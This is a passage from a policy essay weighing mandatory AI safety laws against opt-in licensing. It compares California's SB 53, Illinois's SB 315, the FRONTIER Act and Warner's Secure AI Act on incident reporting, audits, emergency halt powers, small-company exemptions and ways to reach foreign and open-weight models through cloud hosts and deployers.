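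The law should specify what developers must protect and what they must test for, and leave the methods to regulations that an agency can change quickly. For example, a statute could require every frontier developer to find out whether its model can help someone build a biological weapon. If the statute also specified the test, developers might still be running it years after a better one existed.

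The power to halt a release is almost useless if developers can opt out of it. A licensor that tells Larkfield not to release a model is only giving advice if Larkfield can give up its license and release the model next month. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would regulate the largest developers, has the most detailed version of this power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from certain kinds of incident.

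The first order would last up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts.

Under the bill, an order would also bind the developer's affiliates and any company that took over the model. It would cover altered copies of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. Larkfield therefore couldn't avoid the order by selling the model to a subsidiary or releasing it under another name.

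According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer that ignored an order would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. If the model earned $15 million a day, that might not be enough to deter the developer. The threat of criminal charges for wilful violations is probably a stronger deterrent, because revenue from the model can't offset an executive's prison sentence.

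### The floors that exist and the ones in Congress

By early December 2026, some states had passed mandatory safety laws for frontier developers, but Congress hadn't. The table leaves out New York's RAISE Act, which is similar to the California and Illinois laws.

| Law or proposal | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside check | Power to halt a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
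| California's SB 53 | 15 days | Not required | No | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 72 hours | Auditor every year | No | Passed in May 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | 15 days | Licensed auditor every six months | No | Draft of June 2026, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | Yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Yes | Introduced in July 2026, under revision |
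| Warner's Secure AI Act | None in the main provisions | National Security Agency gets access 21 days before release | No | Introduced in July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | None in the main provisions | Yes, for systems already on offer | In a House committee |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and protect their model weights. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) points out that a developer can comply without writing anything useful. Its example is xAI, whose framework covers its safety practices only briefly and in general terms, and it says California has no realistic way to demand more. The law makes reporting mandatory but leaves the content of the safety work largely voluntary.

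Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement. Bullock counted it among the existing state laws in July 2026, although the audits hadn't started yet. He expects auditors to compete by being lenient, because developers pay them and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Larkfield couldn't leave this regime without giving up business in Illinois, but it could switch to a more lenient auditor.

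The Great American AI Act, a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have dealt with this by having a federal agency license the auditors. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the auditors would have checked whether developers followed the rules and whether their safeguards were good enough. But Bullock found that the draft didn't clearly require developers to act on their auditors' recommendations.

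In July the two sponsors introduced the draft's main safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, calls it "a visibility bill at heart", with the emergency power as a "big stick". The Act deals better than the other bills with danger inside the laboratory. Every three months, large developers would normally have to send the government a summary of the risks from their own use of their models. The verifiers that inspect the largest developers would also have to consider internal use, and to tell the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

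Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the National Security Agency the weights of each covered model, and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that the agency could offer guidance but couldn't block the release or make the developer fix anything. The bill has no provision for tests that take longer than 21 days.

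This would improve on the voluntary scheme that President Trump created in June, because a developer could no longer lawfully release a covered model without first giving the agency access. But the fine for withholding access starts at only $100,000 a day. If Larkfield released a model 21 days early, the minimum fine would be $2.1 million, while a model that made $2 million a day would earn $42 million. A court could set a higher fine, but the bill would be more convincing if the minimum depended on what the model earned. The bill also covers only models that a developer is about to release commercially, so the agency might never see one that Larkfield kept for its own use.

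None of the federal bills was close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced. In July, King & Spalding thought Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the end of the session. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

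Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The new version would let stricter state laws survive, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), though Trahan hadn't released the full text by 29 November.

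That change could help an opt-in licence, because if stricter state laws survive above a federal minimum, Congress could exempt developers from those laws when they accept an even stricter licence. Residents of those states would give up their own legislature's rules, but they would get more protection than under a general ban on such rules.

### Could compulsion freeze bad rules?

One objection to a mandatory floor is that a bad rule is hard to remove. Developers can leave an opt-in licensor that requires a useless test, which forces the licensor to reconsider. If Congress requires the test, they have to keep running it until Congress changes the law, which may take years.

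The FRONTIER Act also has this problem, although it would make the law too weak instead of too strict. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The government could raise that threshold by regulation but couldn't lower it, so if developers learned to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing, the regulator couldn't bring those models under the law. Warner's bill avoids this by defining covered models by what they can do, but developers would find it harder to know in advance whether the law applied to them.

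A mandatory floor can reduce the danger if it is short and separates duties from methods. The FRONTIER Act would have officials review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year. Congress could also give particular duties an expiry date, so that someone would have to defend them again. If federal law is a minimum, states can try stricter rules before Congress adopts them nationally, which the original version of the bill would not have allowed.

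These replies depend on a competent regulator. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another commentary, lists the many jobs a new Commerce Department official would have, including writing several sets of rules within 180 days. An office without enough engineers might copy whatever large developers already do and then be slow to change it. Bullock answers that the government can't build expertise in a few days during an emergency, so it should start now, even if the first rules are mediocre. He is probably right, but that is a good reason to begin with incident reporting, which needs less technical judgement than deciding whether a model is safe.

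The government can also compel developers without a mandatory law. In June 2026 it used export controls that Congress hadn't designed for AI models, and Anthropic had to switch off two of its models. Bullock criticises the lack of due process. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would get written reasons, a hearing and the conditions for lifting the order. The bill would also make its emergency power the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still cite a different reason, such as espionage, so developers wouldn't be fully protected from improvised orders.

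### Could compulsion protect large companies?

Safety rules can also protect big companies from competition. If audits and reports cost $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in sales would spend 0.05% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with a $50 million budget would spend 10% of it. Large developers may even support a rule because it hurts smaller rivals.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act reply that it leaves start-ups alone. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin says the bill covers only a "handful of companies". Its heavier duties depend on size, measured over three years:

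| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report incidents and publish information about new models |
| Large frontier | Also has over $50 million in revenue and spends at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, hire an auditor every year |
| Very large frontier | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and spends at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

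A developer that barely counted as large would have spent at least $1 billion in three years. If the extra duties cost it $5 million a year, they would add at most 1.5% to its spending, which is unlikely to keep anyone out of the market. Franklin's description isn't quite accurate because a small company that trained a big enough model would still have the duties in the top row. Those duties are fairly light, though.

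Exempting small companies also means that a start-up could spend $300 million on a dangerous model without having to hire an auditor, however careless it was. The emergency power would still apply if the start-up used enough computing, but the government might not know that it needed to use it. A better rule would add duties for a company of any size when its model showed dangerous abilities in a test, and would let the government pay for the extra tests if the company was small.

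An opt-in licence has the same problem, because a start-up that can't afford the audits has to compete without the safe harbour and perhaps without government customers. The concern about large companies is therefore a reason to keep duties cheap for small developers, but only a weak reason to make them optional.

### Reaching foreign and open-weight models

A mandatory floor works only on companies that the government can punish. The U.S. House bill covers anyone "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" who trains a large enough model, which could include a Chinese developer with American customers. But fines do little to deter a company with no staff or property in the United States, especially if it gives its models away and has few American sales to lose.

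The government can instead put duties on companies that deal with the developer, such as cloud hosts and deployers. Cloud hosts rent out the servers on which developers train models and customers run them. Deployers build somebody else's model into their own products; one example is a software company that sells an assistant to hospitals.

Governments can influence training by controlling access to rented servers. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers use restricted chips by renting them in overseas data centres. Lau and colleagues also describe the latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently ban China from remotely accessing the most advanced chips. These measures are meant to deny computing power to Chinese developers altogether. A safety regime could instead let foreign developers rent chips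 if they accepted the mandatory tests and security rules.

This fails if the developer owns enough chips or finds a host that ignores the rules. Enforcement can also be slow compared with the pace of AI development. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, on suspicion of smuggling chips, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce didn't add the company to its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026.

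Hosts can also control who runs a finished model. The law could forbid American hosts from offering a very capable open-weight model until somebody had tested it, and require them to shut it down if the government ordered a halt. If ten hosts each ran a $20 million test on the same model, they would waste $180 million. But if one host's test counted for all of them, each would wait for another to pay for it. A public institute could instead run the test once and charge each host $2 million.

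Timing matters because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. If an institute had started a 21-day test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the first day of sales, the test would have ended ten days after the company published the weights. American hosts could still have refused to offer the model, but anyone with enough servers of their own could have run it.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders might not reach these hosts. An order would bind other people who knew about it and acted "in concert or participation" with the developer. A cloud company that downloaded the weights from a public website could argue that it had never worked with the developer. A law meant to cover open-weight models should therefore name hosts directly.

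Deployers are easier to reach, because a company that sells software to American hospitals usually has an office, a bank account and a reputation. Regulators could require it to use only tested models for sensitive work, report serious incidents and be able to replace a model quickly. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate deployers, so states could impose these requirements without waiting for Congress.

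These duties would prevent some accidents but do little about deliberate attacks. The software company will follow the law, but a criminal who wants help breaking into the hospital will download the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately or on a foreign server. For small models, which don't need a host, the government may have to rely on protecting the likely targets, for example by warning hospitals about weaknesses before an attacker finds them.

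Based on the earlier numbers, domestic rules seem worthwhile even while foreign developers remain free of them. If a sixth developer abroad has a 1% yearly risk and never takes a licence, the total risk is about 5.9% when none of the five domestic developers has a licence and 2.0% when all of them do. Half of that remaining 2.0% comes from abroad. If duties on hosts and deployers halved the foreign developer's risk, the total would fall to about 1.5%, the same improvement as halving the risk at all five licensed developers.
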